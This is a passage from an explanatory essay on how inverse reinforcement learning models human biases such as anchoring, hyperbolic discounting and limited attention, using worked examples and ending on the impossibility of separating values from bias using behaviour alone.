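The incentives shifted the weights in the predicted direction in both experiments. The weights are harder to interpret, because the true departure times were drawn at random. Even an ideal forecaster would guess close to the average delay and so would appear to adjust too little. The supplied anchors had a modest effect, with predictions averaging 10.0 minutes after the low anchor and 12.1 after the high one. The buses in the paper's example timetable were 20 minutes apart, which would put the two anchors 20 minutes apart as well and make their weight about 0.1.

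The experiments therefore show that people predict less accurately when they hurry, but they are weaker evidence that hurrying makes an irrelevant number more influential. Röseler and colleagues also question whether the effect is anchoring at all. In the preregistered study of 1,968 people, incentives did not weaken anchoring, which also counts against the theory. The model is about quantities that have a true answer, such as bus times, so applying it to the price of the paperback means treating Maya's own valuation as a fact that she is unsure of and has to estimate.

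### Selective memory and distorted scales

An anchor could also change what people think about, even if they don't adjust from it. Mussweiler and Strack proposed this *selective accessibility* model in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). Someone who considers whether a book is worth £10 looks for reasons why it might be, which *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* calls "positive hypothesis testing". Those reasons are still easy to recall when they have to name a price.

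In a toy version, half of what Maya knows about the paperback suggests a value of £1 (the cover is torn and she will read it once) and half suggests £3 (she likes the author). She states the average of whatever comes to mind. If she recalls both halves equally, she states £2. If the £10 question makes the favourable facts twice as likely to come to mind as the unfavourable ones, her average price rises to (£1 + 2 × £3)/3 = £2.33. No anchor can raise it above £3, because nothing she knows supports a higher price.

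For some years, researchers used selective accessibility to explain the effects of anchors supplied by an experimenter, and adjustment to explain the effects of starting points people generated themselves. Röseler and colleagues report that the field has since dropped this division, and they think later experiments falsified selective accessibility.

According to Frederick and Mochon's theory of *scale distortion*, the anchor changes how large a given number of pounds feels to Maya but leaves her impression of the book unchanged. After she has thought about £10, £2 feels like very little, so she needs a bigger number to express the same liking. In symbols, her response is y = gₐ(v), where gₐ translates her impression v into pounds and is the only part that depends on the anchor.

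Hatcher describes one of their experiments, in which people chose from a list the animal whose weight was closest to 1,000 pounds. Those who had first estimated the weight of a wolf chose animals whose actual weight averaged 2,170 pounds, compared with 1,385 pounds for everyone else. After people think about a wolf, 1,000 pounds seems heavier, so they match it to a heavier animal, even if their idea of how big a cow or a hippo is hasn't changed.

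Other results are hard to explain by the response scale alone. In an experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir, which Hatcher also discusses, people lengthened a short line or erased part of a long one to make it 3.5 inches. The lengthened lines came out too short and the shortened ones too long, even when participants could see a line of the correct length. *Anchoring without scale distortion* tested the theory more directly by inserting twelve questions, about other values on the same scale, between each anchor and the estimate it was meant to influence. These questions should have reset the scale, but the original anchor still moved the estimate, and the number people considered just before the estimate had little effect.

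### Reasonable inference from a number

An anchored price can also be the correct response to evidence. Suppose Maya has a rough impression, s, of what the paperback is worth to her, and takes the anchor as a second, independent estimate. If both estimates are right on average and have normally distributed errors, the best way to combine them is

(1 − w)s + wa, with w = (error variance of s) / (error variance of s + error variance of a).

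When the variances are 3 and 7, w is 0.3 and the formula is identical to the linear anchoring model. This weight should be larger for unfamiliar goods, because people's own impressions of them are imprecise, and zero for a number that the person knows is random.

Outside the laboratory, someone who asks whether an item costs more or less than £10 usually has a reason for choosing £10, so people who mistake an experiment's random number for evidence may still be reasoning sensibly from it.

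Cunningham (2024), in *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs*, extends this explanation to numbers that people know to be irrelevant. In his model an automatic process forms a first judgement from cues that are usually informative, such as prices, and passes on only its conclusion. The conscious mind knows that today's number is random but does not know how much weight the automatic process gave it, and so cannot subtract the right amount. He compares the arrangement to a person following a bloodhound, who can feel the dog pull but cannot smell what it smells. Formally, a bias arises when

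E[v | E[v | x], z] ≠ E[v | x, z],

where x stands for the cues available to the automatic process and z for what the person knows consciously. The left side is an estimate based on the automatic conclusion plus the conscious knowledge, and the right side is an estimate based on all the information together.

Cunningham's model predicts that higher pay will not reduce anchoring once people are attentive, which is consistent with the preregistered incentives study. The wine experiment is harder for the model to explain, because participants ignored a price they had rolled on a die. Perhaps the automatic process can recognise a die roll as meaningless, but the model would then need an independent account of which facts that process can use.

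### What the explanations imply for the underlying value

Suppose an observer knows that Maya stated £4.40 after seeing £10. The linear formula with w = 0.3 gives £2, but whether that is correct depends on why her price changed.

If the £10 came from a bookseller who knows the book well, £4.40 may be the best available estimate of what the book is worth to her. Adjusting it to £2 would discard information that she was right to use. If the £10 was instead a random number that she mistook for a real price, the anchor has distorted her beliefs, and the observer should estimate what she would pay if she knew where the number came from. Telling her might work just as well, unless Cunningham is right that such knowledge comes too late to undo the first judgement.

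In the adjustment and memory models, the error occurs in the evaluation. Maya may know that the number is meaningless and still stop adjusting too soon or recall an unbalanced set of facts. Her underlying value is the answer she would have reached with more time or more balanced recall. Under the resource-rational model, the observer can undo the weighted average, but has to use a different w for a hurried decision than for an important one. If she stopped at the edge of a plausible range, £4.40 is the top of that range, and the observer should subtract half the range's width, however large the anchor was. Under selective accessibility, the right correction depends on what she knows about the book.

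Scale distortion affects only the report. If Maya would rather have a sandwich than the book, she would still choose the sandwich after seeing £10, though she would state a higher price for the book. An anchor that raised her beliefs about the book or her evaluation of it, but not of the sandwich, could reverse that choice. An observer who accepts scale distortion could therefore trust her choices between goods and correct only her prices.

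A distorted report can still cost her money. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with prices drawn uniformly between £0 and £10, she loses 29p on average by stating £4.40 for a book worth £2 to her.

All of these corrections assume that Maya had a value for the book before anyone mentioned a number. If she had none, as coherent arbitrariness allows, v is only the price she would have stated without the anchor.

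### The anchor as part of the state

A formula is enough to model a single stated price, but people also encounter numbers during longer decisions. In a Markov decision process, a policy can depend only on the current state. When a bookstall offers Maya a paperback at a given price, an ordinary description of the state would be the same whether or not she has just seen £10 somewhere else. The state has to include that number for her behaviour to depend on it.

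The expanded state is a pair (s, m), where s is the ordinary state and m is the last number Maya saw before the current offer. Each price she sees becomes the new m for her next decision. m does not affect the outcomes of her actions, and the reward R still depends only on s and the action, so an optimal planner acts the same way whatever m is. The anchored planner evaluates actions using (1 − w)v + wm wherever the optimal planner would use v. R could also depend on m mathematically, so leaving m out of the reward function is an assumption about what Maya values.

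Suppose Maya passes two stalls that sell the same paperback, which is still worth £2 to her. She can buy it at the first stall or walk on, and at the second she can buy it for £3 or leave. The reward for buying is the book's value minus the price, and the reward for leaving is zero. Buying at the second stall would lose her £1, so an optimal planner leaves without the book.

If the first stall charges £10, she walks on. At the second stall m is £10, so the book seems to her to be worth £4.40, and she buys it for £3, an apparent gain of £1.40. Any first price above £5.33 has this effect, because 0.7 × £2 + 0.3m is then more than £3. Adding Boltzmann noise with β = 1 per pound gives the probabilities in the last column.

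| Price at the first stall | Apparent value at the second | Apparent gain from paying £3 | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price shown | £2.00 | −£1.00 | 27% |
| £4 | £2.60 | −£0.40 | 40% |
| £10 | £4.40 | £1.40 | 80% |

The true gain is −£1 in every row. Suppose an observer leaves m out of the state and watches many people like Maya arrive from the £10 stall. The observer will see 80% of them pay £3 for the book and, using the ordinary Boltzmann planner with the correct β, will conclude that it is worth £4.40 to them.

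The £3 price tag may also act as an anchor. If it acts on top of the earlier anchor, her valuation falls to 0.7 × £4.40 + 0.3 × £3 = £3.98 and she still buys, since a pull towards £3 can't take her valuation below £3. If it replaces the earlier anchor, her valuation is £2.30 and she leaves. Whether an early price affects her later choice can therefore depend on the rule for updating m.

The planner also needs an assumption about whether Maya foresees her own anchoring. Suppose going straight home from the first stall has a reward of zero, and looking around the second stall is worth 20p to her. If she plans using her current £2 valuation of the book, she expects to look around and buy nothing, so she walks on. She then buys the book and ends up 80p worse off than if she had gone home. If she foresees the purchase and counts the £1 she would lose on it, she goes home. An observer who did not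 allow for this foresight might conclude that she dislikes the second stall.

The simplest model stores only the last number, but the evidence suggests that this is often too simple. People still responded to an earlier number about the same item when twelve questions separated it from the estimate, and in the sound experiment with three anchors, the first mattered more than the most recent. In *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, Frederick and Mochon (2013) argue that one judgement influences another under much narrower conditions than some theories suggest, but much wider conditions than other theories suggest.

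People may also start from their own previous answer. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a sampling model in which a person who draws few samples stays close to their starting point. This produces anchoring when an experimenter sets the starting point, and it makes people repeat their last prediction when they start from their belief in the previous round.

A more realistic state might therefore hold one number for each good, such as the first price Maya considered for it or the last price she stated. The observer needs a record of those numbers to use such a model, but a stall's sales ledger lists the £3 she paid and not the £10 tag she walked past.

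## Planner models of impatience, false belief, limited attention and other biases

The anchored planner goes wrong in one place, by putting a distorted value where the optimal planner puts the true one. Researchers have modelled many other biases in the same spirit, by changing one piece of the optimal planner's calculation. That calculation is the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the most reward a person can expect from there on:

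V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′) [r + γV(s′)], with the sum over possible next states s′.

P(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r is the reward for that step. The sum is the action's Q-value, and the maximum selects the best action. A planner can solve the equation by *value iteration*. It guesses a value for every state, uses the right-hand side to compute new values from those guesses, and repeats with the new values until they stop changing. For Maya at the street corner, V is 9, the value of walking on to the café.

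### One changed term at a time

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) changed each part of this equation in turn to simulate biased people and test how well an observer infers their rewards. The table lists their planners. "Rescaled" means divided by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Part changed | Bias | What replaces it | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noisy choice | Average of the Q-values, weighted by exp(βQ) | β is infinite |
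| Probabilities | Illusion of control | P(s′)ⁿ, rescaled | n = 1 |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) × exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]), rescaled | ω = 0 |
| Reward | Loss aversion | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 − r) for losses | Never exactly |
| Sum | Duration neglect | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | Never exactly |
| Discount | Myopia | A smaller γ | γ has its true value |
| Discount | Short horizon | Only h rounds of value iteration | h is infinite |
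| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | [r + V(s′)] / [1 + kV(s′)] | k = 0, if later rewards count in full |

The noisy planner includes the chance of its own mistakes when it calculates values. With β = 1, the value of the corner falls from 9 to 8.86, because Maya assigns a 5% chance to ending up with the donut.

Suppose the café is open with probability 0.6 and Maya gets nothing if it is closed. Walking on is then worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so she should take the donut. Under the illusion of control with n = 2, she acts as if the probability were 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, which makes the walk worth 6.2, so she sets off. Optimism with ω = 0.1 raises the probability to 0.79, and she also sets off. The two biases shift the probability in opposite directions if the café is more likely to be closed. When the true probability is 0.4, the illusion of control lowers it to 0.31, because it exaggerates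 whichever outcome is more likely, while optimism raises it to 0.62.

Loss aversion can lead Maya to refuse a favourable gamble, such as an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 6, which is worth 2 on average. With c = 1, she values it at (log 11 − log 7)/2 = 0.23 and accepts. With c = 2, losses count double, so she values it at −0.75 and refuses. Chan and colleagues point out that changing the reward in this way is equivalent to planning optimally with a different reward function. An observer who sees Maya refuse therefore cannot tell from this choice whether she misjudges losses or really minds them that much.

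A planner with duration neglect judges an experience by its best moment. When α = 1, it picks a single hour worth 5 over three hours worth 4 each.

Myopia and a short horizon affect choices differently. If Maya is myopic with γ = 0.5, she would still walk on for a café meal worth more than 12. If her horizon is h = 1, she is a greedy planner and takes the donut however good the café is.

Applying the formula in the last row repeatedly gives a single reward R that is d steps away a value of R / (1 + kdR). This is a hyperbola in the delay, but large rewards shrink proportionally faster than small ones. With k = 0.1, one step of delay halves a reward of 10 but reduces a reward of 1 by only 9%. Most studies of impatience instead discount rewards by a factor that depends only on the delay.

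### Impatience and changes of mind

That simpler weight is 1 / (1 + kd) for a reward d steps away. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. With k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 today, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because a 30-day delay multiplies the value of both payments by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that it is the only form of discounting that never produces one.

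A discount curve with reversals does not settle what a person does, because a planner model must also specify how they deal with their own future changes of mind. Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has joined, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so going through with it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. They define three planners, each of which handles this differently:

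- A *resolute* planner sticks to the original plan, so it joins and exercises.
- A *naive* planner expects to stick to the plan but reconsiders at every step, so it joins and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* planner foresees that it would go home, so it never joins.

All three planners are the same when discounting is exponential. To allow for noise, Skalse and Abate put each planner's Q-values into the Boltzmann formula. The resolute version must then track how much time has passed since the start. The sophisticated version needs a tie-breaking rule, because one reward function can permit several sophisticated policies with different Q-values.

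Hyperbolic discounting may be a rational response to uncertain risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a widely adopted explanation in which a reward might become unavailable at any moment, at a constant but unknown rate. If the person's uncertainty about that rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward is still there after a delay d is exactly 1 / (1 + kd). But someone who reasons this way would also learn from experience. If the reward is still available after one step, the risk is probably lower than they feared, and k falls from 1 to 1/2. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/1.5 = 4, so they exercise as planned. This explanation therefore justifies the discount curve and the resolute planner, but not the change of mind.

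The discount curve is difficult to measure from behaviour in practice. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated planners with *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which applies one extra penalty to everything after the present, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. They assume that some circumstances affect a person's future without affecting the reward they get now. Under this kind of assumption, the data usually determine both discount factors in principle, but the estimates are imprecise because the assumption poorly captures preference reversals, the distinguishing feature of present bias.

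### Temptation, false belief and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues put naive and sophisticated planners into a model that infers preferences. In their notation, translated to match the symbols above, the expected value of an action at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

and the person chooses a with probability proportional to exp(β EU). Real choices always have d = 0. The planners differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. A naive planner predicts it using delay d + 1, as though their later self will weigh things as they do now. A sophisticated planner predicts it using delay 0, which is how their later self will in fact choose.

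Suppose Maya can reach one branch of a donut chain in 4 minutes. The café is 6 minutes away by a street that passes a second branch after 5 minutes, or 7 minutes away by a detour with no donut shops. Donuts are worth 6 to her, the café is worth 10, and k is 1 per minute.

| Destination | Minutes away | Worth at the start | 
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| Second donut shop | 5 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
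| Café, by the short route | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Café, by the detour | 7 | 10/8 = 1.25 |

If Maya is naive, she takes the short route. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 6 to her and the café, a minute away, is worth 5, so she goes in. If she is sophisticated, she takes the detour because she knows that the short route will end with a donut, which is worth 1.00 to her when she chooses her route.

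Either walk lets an observer put limits on the café's value to Maya. The naive Maya passed up the nearer donut shop to head for the café, so the café must be worth more than 8.4 to her. She then gave in, so it must be worth less than 12. By the same reasoning, the detour puts the value between 9.6 and 12, because if it were above 12 she could have trusted herself on the short route. These limits assume that the observer knows k and that Maya makes no random errors. Evans and colleagues relax both assumptions and still find that the café has to be better than the donuts, but not so much better that Maya would resist temptation.

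They also allow for false beliefs. A person in their model has a probability distribution over how the world might be, plans by averaging over it, and updates it by Bayes' rule when they see something new. Suppose there is a noodle shop on the way to the café, and it is closed. Someone who walks past it and eats at the café may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles and found the door locked. If the observer thinks the person believed the shop was open, the walk is evidence that they like noodles. If the person knew it was closed, the walk gives no information about noodles. (A false belief of this kind disappears once the person sees the door, whereas the optimism in Chan and colleagues' catalogue distorts every uncertain step.)

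The observer therefore has to infer several things at once: the person's beliefs, p(s); the reward function, R; the type of planner, Y, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting; the strength of discounting, k; and the noise parameter, β. With θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, β), Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ).

Evans and colleagues gave every component an independent uniform prior over a limited range and calculated the posterior on a grid. They wrote each planner as a short program in a language that performs inference automatically, so adding a bias means changing a few lines.

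This is the model that gave a probability of 0.59 that an agent preferred the vegetarian café after it had chosen the donut chain in two of three episodes. The café visit was a detour like Maya's, which a planner who simply preferred donuts would have had no reason to make. A planner who preferred the café could easily have ended up with donuts in the other two episodes. Each restaurant in the model has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting at the door even when the café is better overall.

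The researchers asked people to make the same inferences, to check whether they were sensible. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive walk or the detour, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the café. They then rated four explanations. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for the naive walk, and avoiding temptation for the detour. Wanting variety, or simply liking donuts or long walks, scored lower.

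The second experiment left out the earlier episodes, and people wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the detour. They now mostly wrote about false beliefs ("He did not know there was a closer location") or plain preferences, and less often about temptation. The model also ranked temptation below those explanations, because temptation fits the walk only if the café's value lies in a narrow range, like Maya's 8.4 to 12. The three most likely explanations were the same for people and the model in both cases.

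In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits, and 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result still shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they like best.

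Agreement with human judges is limited evidence that the inferred preferences are right. The agents were drawings on a grid and had no preferences to recover, and people's intuitions about temptation could be wrong in the same way as the model. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Limited computation

A person may also choose badly because the better option is hard to find. The Boltzmann planner can't represent this, because the probability it gives an action depends only on how good the action is. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. This person goes to the orange star when the way is obvious, but to the blue one when the orange star takes more searching to find, even if the path to the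 orange star is no longer than before.

Jacob and colleagues replace the noise parameter with a *budget*, b, which is the number of steps a person's planning runs for before they act:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) π(a | s; R, b).

In one model, the person plans with an *anytime algorithm*, which can stop after any number of steps and return an answer. The observer has to run the algorithm only once, up to the largest step budget, to get the answers for all the smaller budgets.

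In a test with five simulated agents in a maze, whose search budgets ranged from 1 to 20 steps, this model predicted 44% of the agents' moves, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. The budget model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its wrong predictions to errors in the rewards it inferred. This is discouraging for anyone who mainly wants to know the rewards, especially since the agents planned the way the model assumed.

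With real people, the budget model had little or no advantage. In human chess games it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best existing method. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, it matched the Boltzmann model with players grouped by skill and did slightly worse with rounds grouped by difficulty. The inferred budgets still look meaningful, because in chess they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

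How far ahead people plan probably also varies from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted one reward function together with a planning depth that depends on the current state. They trained a separate policy for each depth on the shared reward, then learned how much weight to give each policy in each state. Their data came from 52 people steering a figure across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

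| Share of moves predicted correctly | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary improved the predictions, although imitating people directly worked better. The inferred rewards changed much less. Rewards from the new method and the standard one correlated at about 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for overtaking, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell from the better predictions whether the new rewards are closer to them.

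Each policy adds up rewards explicitly over its own number of steps and uses a learned estimate of everything beyond, so a policy with a depth of two still takes the third step into account. Kim and colleagues found that the inferred depth varied less in more anxious people (a correlation of −0.30), but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for task performance. In the highway task, more impulsive people changed their depth more when they came up behind another car, but that measure agreed only weakly between training runs.

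Some situations give no evidence of how far ahead a planner looks. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated planners who accept a penalty to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. In a tree with two levels, planners who looked one, two or three steps ahead behaved identically, so inferring the number of steps was no more accurate than guessing. In a tree with five levels, the inference was correct 69% of the time.

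### Limited attention

People also plan without noticing everything in front of them. A driver overtaking another car should keep track of that car and of traffic in the passing lane, but can safely ignore a car parked at the roadside. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) aims to infer from people's actions what they tend to notice and ignore.

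Their model calls the set of objects a person attends to a *construal*, C. The person follows the policy π_C, which would be optimal if the objects in C were the only ones there. The value of a construal is the reward that this policy really earns, with every object present, minus 1 for each object attended to:

VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|.

VOR is short for "value of representation". A person who attended only to what was worth the effort would favour construals with a high VOR. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias, H, which is a weighted count of the objects of each kind in the construal. The weight λ for a kind of object is positive if the person tends to notice it and negative if they tend to overlook it. The probability of a construal is then

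P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C)).

Suppose noticing a patch of ice raises a driver's expected reward from 84 to 90. After subtracting 1 for the effort, noticing it is better by 5, and an unbiased driver notices it 99.3% of the time. Someone who has always driven in a warm climate might have a weight of −10 on ice, which makes noticing it worse by 5, so they notice it only 0.7% of the time.

The observer sees the driving but not the construal, and so has to add up the probability of the observed actions under every construal the driver might have had:

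P(actions | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁) × Πₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ).

The model assumes that the driver chooses a construal in the first state, s₁, and keeps it, so the product covers all the actions in one drive. The best estimate of λ is the value that maximizes this probability.

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for each kind of object, and had each complete 125 drives across 25 layouts. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did worse on parked cars, where a bias would do the most damage. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the drive, so even a driver with a weight of −50 will almost certainly notice one that is in the way. Drivers with very different weights therefore behave alike.

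They then checked whether ordinary IRL could explain the same behaviour through rewards. In one layout they simulated 100 drives by someone who tends to overlook ice, and gave the IRL model the true rewards plus an adjustable bonus for driving on ice between cones. The model could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of noise. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed mainly the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This shows that adjusting the rewards can't always compensate for a wrong planner, but the researchers chose the layout to make that point and allowed only a narrow range of rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that every policy can be split into a planner and a reward function in more than one way still applies when the reward function can take any form.

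The last test used ten traffic scenes from a public dataset of real driving recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Enumerating every set of vehicles would have taken too long, so each construal contained just one other vehicle. To simulate a driver who saw only that vehicle, Banerjee and colleagues hid the rest from an already trained driving policy. The biases concerned a vehicle's distance from the driver's direction of travel, its heading, and whether it was on a collision course. For 215 simulated drivers, the method recovered the weights reliably from 80 drives of nine seconds each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

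The method inferred the biases of simulated drivers in real scenes. These drivers followed exactly the model that the method assumes, and the method was given their rewards. A human driver's attention shifts during a drive, for instance when a child runs into the road, and their rewards are as unknown as their biases. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on people and joint inference of rewards and attention to future work.

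### How anchoring differs

Most of these planners alter a term already in the Bellman equation. An observer allowing for myopia or optimism has to estimate an extra parameter, but doesn't need any extra facts about the situation. To allow for anchoring, the observer also needs to know which number Maya last saw, because the anchored planner's state includes it.

Anchoring is one of several biases that involve memory. A false belief depends on what a person has seen before, and a resolute planner has to remember when it made its plan. But an optimal planner would also keep track of beliefs about whether the café is open, because they affect how much reward Maya can expect, while it would ignore the irrelevant number that causes anchoring.

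A planner model of loss aversion may need to store extra information, depending on how it defines a loss. In Chan and colleagues' formula, a loss is any reward below zero, which the observer can work out from the reward function. If Maya instead feels a loss whenever she pays more than she expected, the planner has to store the expected price, much as an anchored planner stores the last number she saw.

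The driver's construal is the thing most similar to an anchor. It forms early and shapes everything the driver does afterwards, and the observer can't see it. Banerjee and colleagues sum over all the possible construals, which they can do because the candidates are sets of objects in a scene that the observer can see. An observer with no record of Maya's anchors could in principle sum over every number she might have encountered, but would first have to say how likely each one was.

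## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from bias

Suppose an observer has a record of every number Maya has seen and knows what price she would state after any anchor. The observer could predict her prices perfectly but still not know what the paperback is worth to her. An unbiased person who also values something besides the book could state exactly the same prices.

### A taste for staying near the anchor

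Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with the random price spread evenly between £0 and £10, the expected gain from stating y is

v²/20 − (y − v)²/20,

a constant minus the cost of missing v. Maya's anchored planner returns (1 − w)v + wa.

Nora also values the paperback at v, and she plans perfectly. But she feels uncomfortable naming a price far from the last number she heard, and this discomfort is part of her reward function:

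v²/20 − (y − v)²/20 − k(y − a)²/20, where k = w/(1 − w).

Her reward is highest where its slope is zero, which requires (y − v) + k(y − a) = 0, or y = (v + ka)/(1 + k). Since 1 + k = 1/(1 − w), this simplifies to

y = (1 − w)v + wa.

Nora and Maya therefore state the same price for every value and anchor in the range. With v = £2, w = 0.3 and a = £10, k is about 0.43 and both state £4.40. The table shows Nora's expected reward at that price and others.

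| Price stated | Expected gain from buying | Cost of being far from £10 | Nora's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2.00 | £0.20 | £1.37 | −£1.17 |
| £4.00 | £0.00 | £0.77 | −£0.77 |
| £4.40 | −£0.09 | £0.67 | −£0.76 |
| £5.00 | −£0.25 | £0.54 | −£0.79 |
| £10.00 | −£3.00 | £0.00 | −£3.00 |

An assistant naming prices on the two women's behalf should state £2 for Maya, who loses 29p on average by stating £4.40. It should state £4.40 for Nora, who would lose 41p by stating £2.

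The random variation in Maya's and Nora's prices is not enough to separate values from bias. With the same β, the variance of Nora's prices is 30% smaller than Maya's, because her reward falls more steeply on either side of £4.40. But the difference disappears if Nora's β is 30% lower, and an observer rarely knows β. Even an observer who knows it can't rule out a different taste that would produce the same prices as Maya's bias. For example, someone who, after hearing £10, gets 24p of pleasure from each pound in the price they name would name prices with the same average and spread as Maya's.

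The post *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a similar example with two biases. A bidder values their favourite kind of chocolate at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each auction, an announcer mentions either 60 or 0, which moves the bid up or down by €10. The bidder may also have a "connotation bias", which adds €10 to bids for milk chocolate because "sweet" sounds pleasant and takes €10 off bids for dark chocolate because "sour" does not. Six kinds of people make identical bids:

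| Biases | Favourite chocolate | What else the person values |
|---|---|---|
| None | Milk | Bidding near the announced number |
| Anchoring | Milk | Nothing |
| Connotation | Dark | Bidding near the announced number |
| Anchoring and connotation | Dark | Nothing |
| None | Dark | Bidding near the number, and pleasant descriptions |
| Anchoring | Dark | Pleasant descriptions |

The observer can't even tell which of the six chocolates the bidder prefers. If each is equally likely to be the favourite, identifying it takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not contain.

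A natural test is to let people choose the announced number themselves. Nora would choose £2, which gives her the full gain from the purchase and no discomfort. Maya would also choose £2 if she knew she was prone to anchoring, because that number would do no harm. If she did not know, she might choose at random, and the test would then seem to distinguish her from Nora. But an additional taste for choosing announced numbers at random would also explain that result. According to the post, this extra taste looks contrived only because we already assume a good deal about people, such as that they want money and that they either correct for the announced number or believe it is irrelevant.

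### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem arises for any behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π and how the environment works, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into that policy. They prove this in one line by letting the planner return π whatever reward function it receives. Maya's prices are therefore consistent with the paperback being worth £2 to her, or £50, or with her hating it.

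They then build three decompositions directly from the policy, which they call degenerate:

- The *indifferent* planner, p_π, follows π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner, p_g, goes with a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function, −R_π, gives −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

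A planner p turns a reward function R into the observed policy, π = p(R). The planner −p turns any reward function into the policy that p would produce from its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R) and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Every decomposition (p, R) thus has a partner, (−p, −R), that fits the policy equally well but reverses everything the person values.

The next table applies these decompositions to Maya's price of £4.40. The last column gives the price an assistant would state for her if it accepted that row's account of her values.

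| Planner | What Maya values | Was £4.40 a mistake? | Assistant's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | Gaining from the purchase | Yes, it cost 29p | £2.00 |
| Optimal | Gaining, and staying near the anchor | No | £4.40 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | No | Any |
| Greedy | Doing exactly what she does | No | £4.40 |
| Anti-greedy | Doing anything else | Yes, the worst choice | Any except £4.40 |
| Anchored, with the sign reversed | Losing on the purchase | Yes, it cost £2.91 | £10.00 |

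Opposite values can also lead to the same action for ordinary reasons, which is easier to believe than someone who tries to lose money and fails just as an anchored bargain hunter would. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand that only four tens would beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens.

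The ambiguity between values and bias differs from the better-known kinds in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward does not change what a person should do, so not knowing the scale is harmless. Other ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner, but watching an optimal person in enough different environments can resolve it. More environments do not help when the planner is unknown, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the complete policy.

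### Regret when behaviour rules nothing out

An assistant that does not know which reward function is right could look for a compromise. If it knows that its client is either Maya or Nora, it can state £3.31, which costs either of them only about 9p. The loss is small because their rewards differ only moderately.

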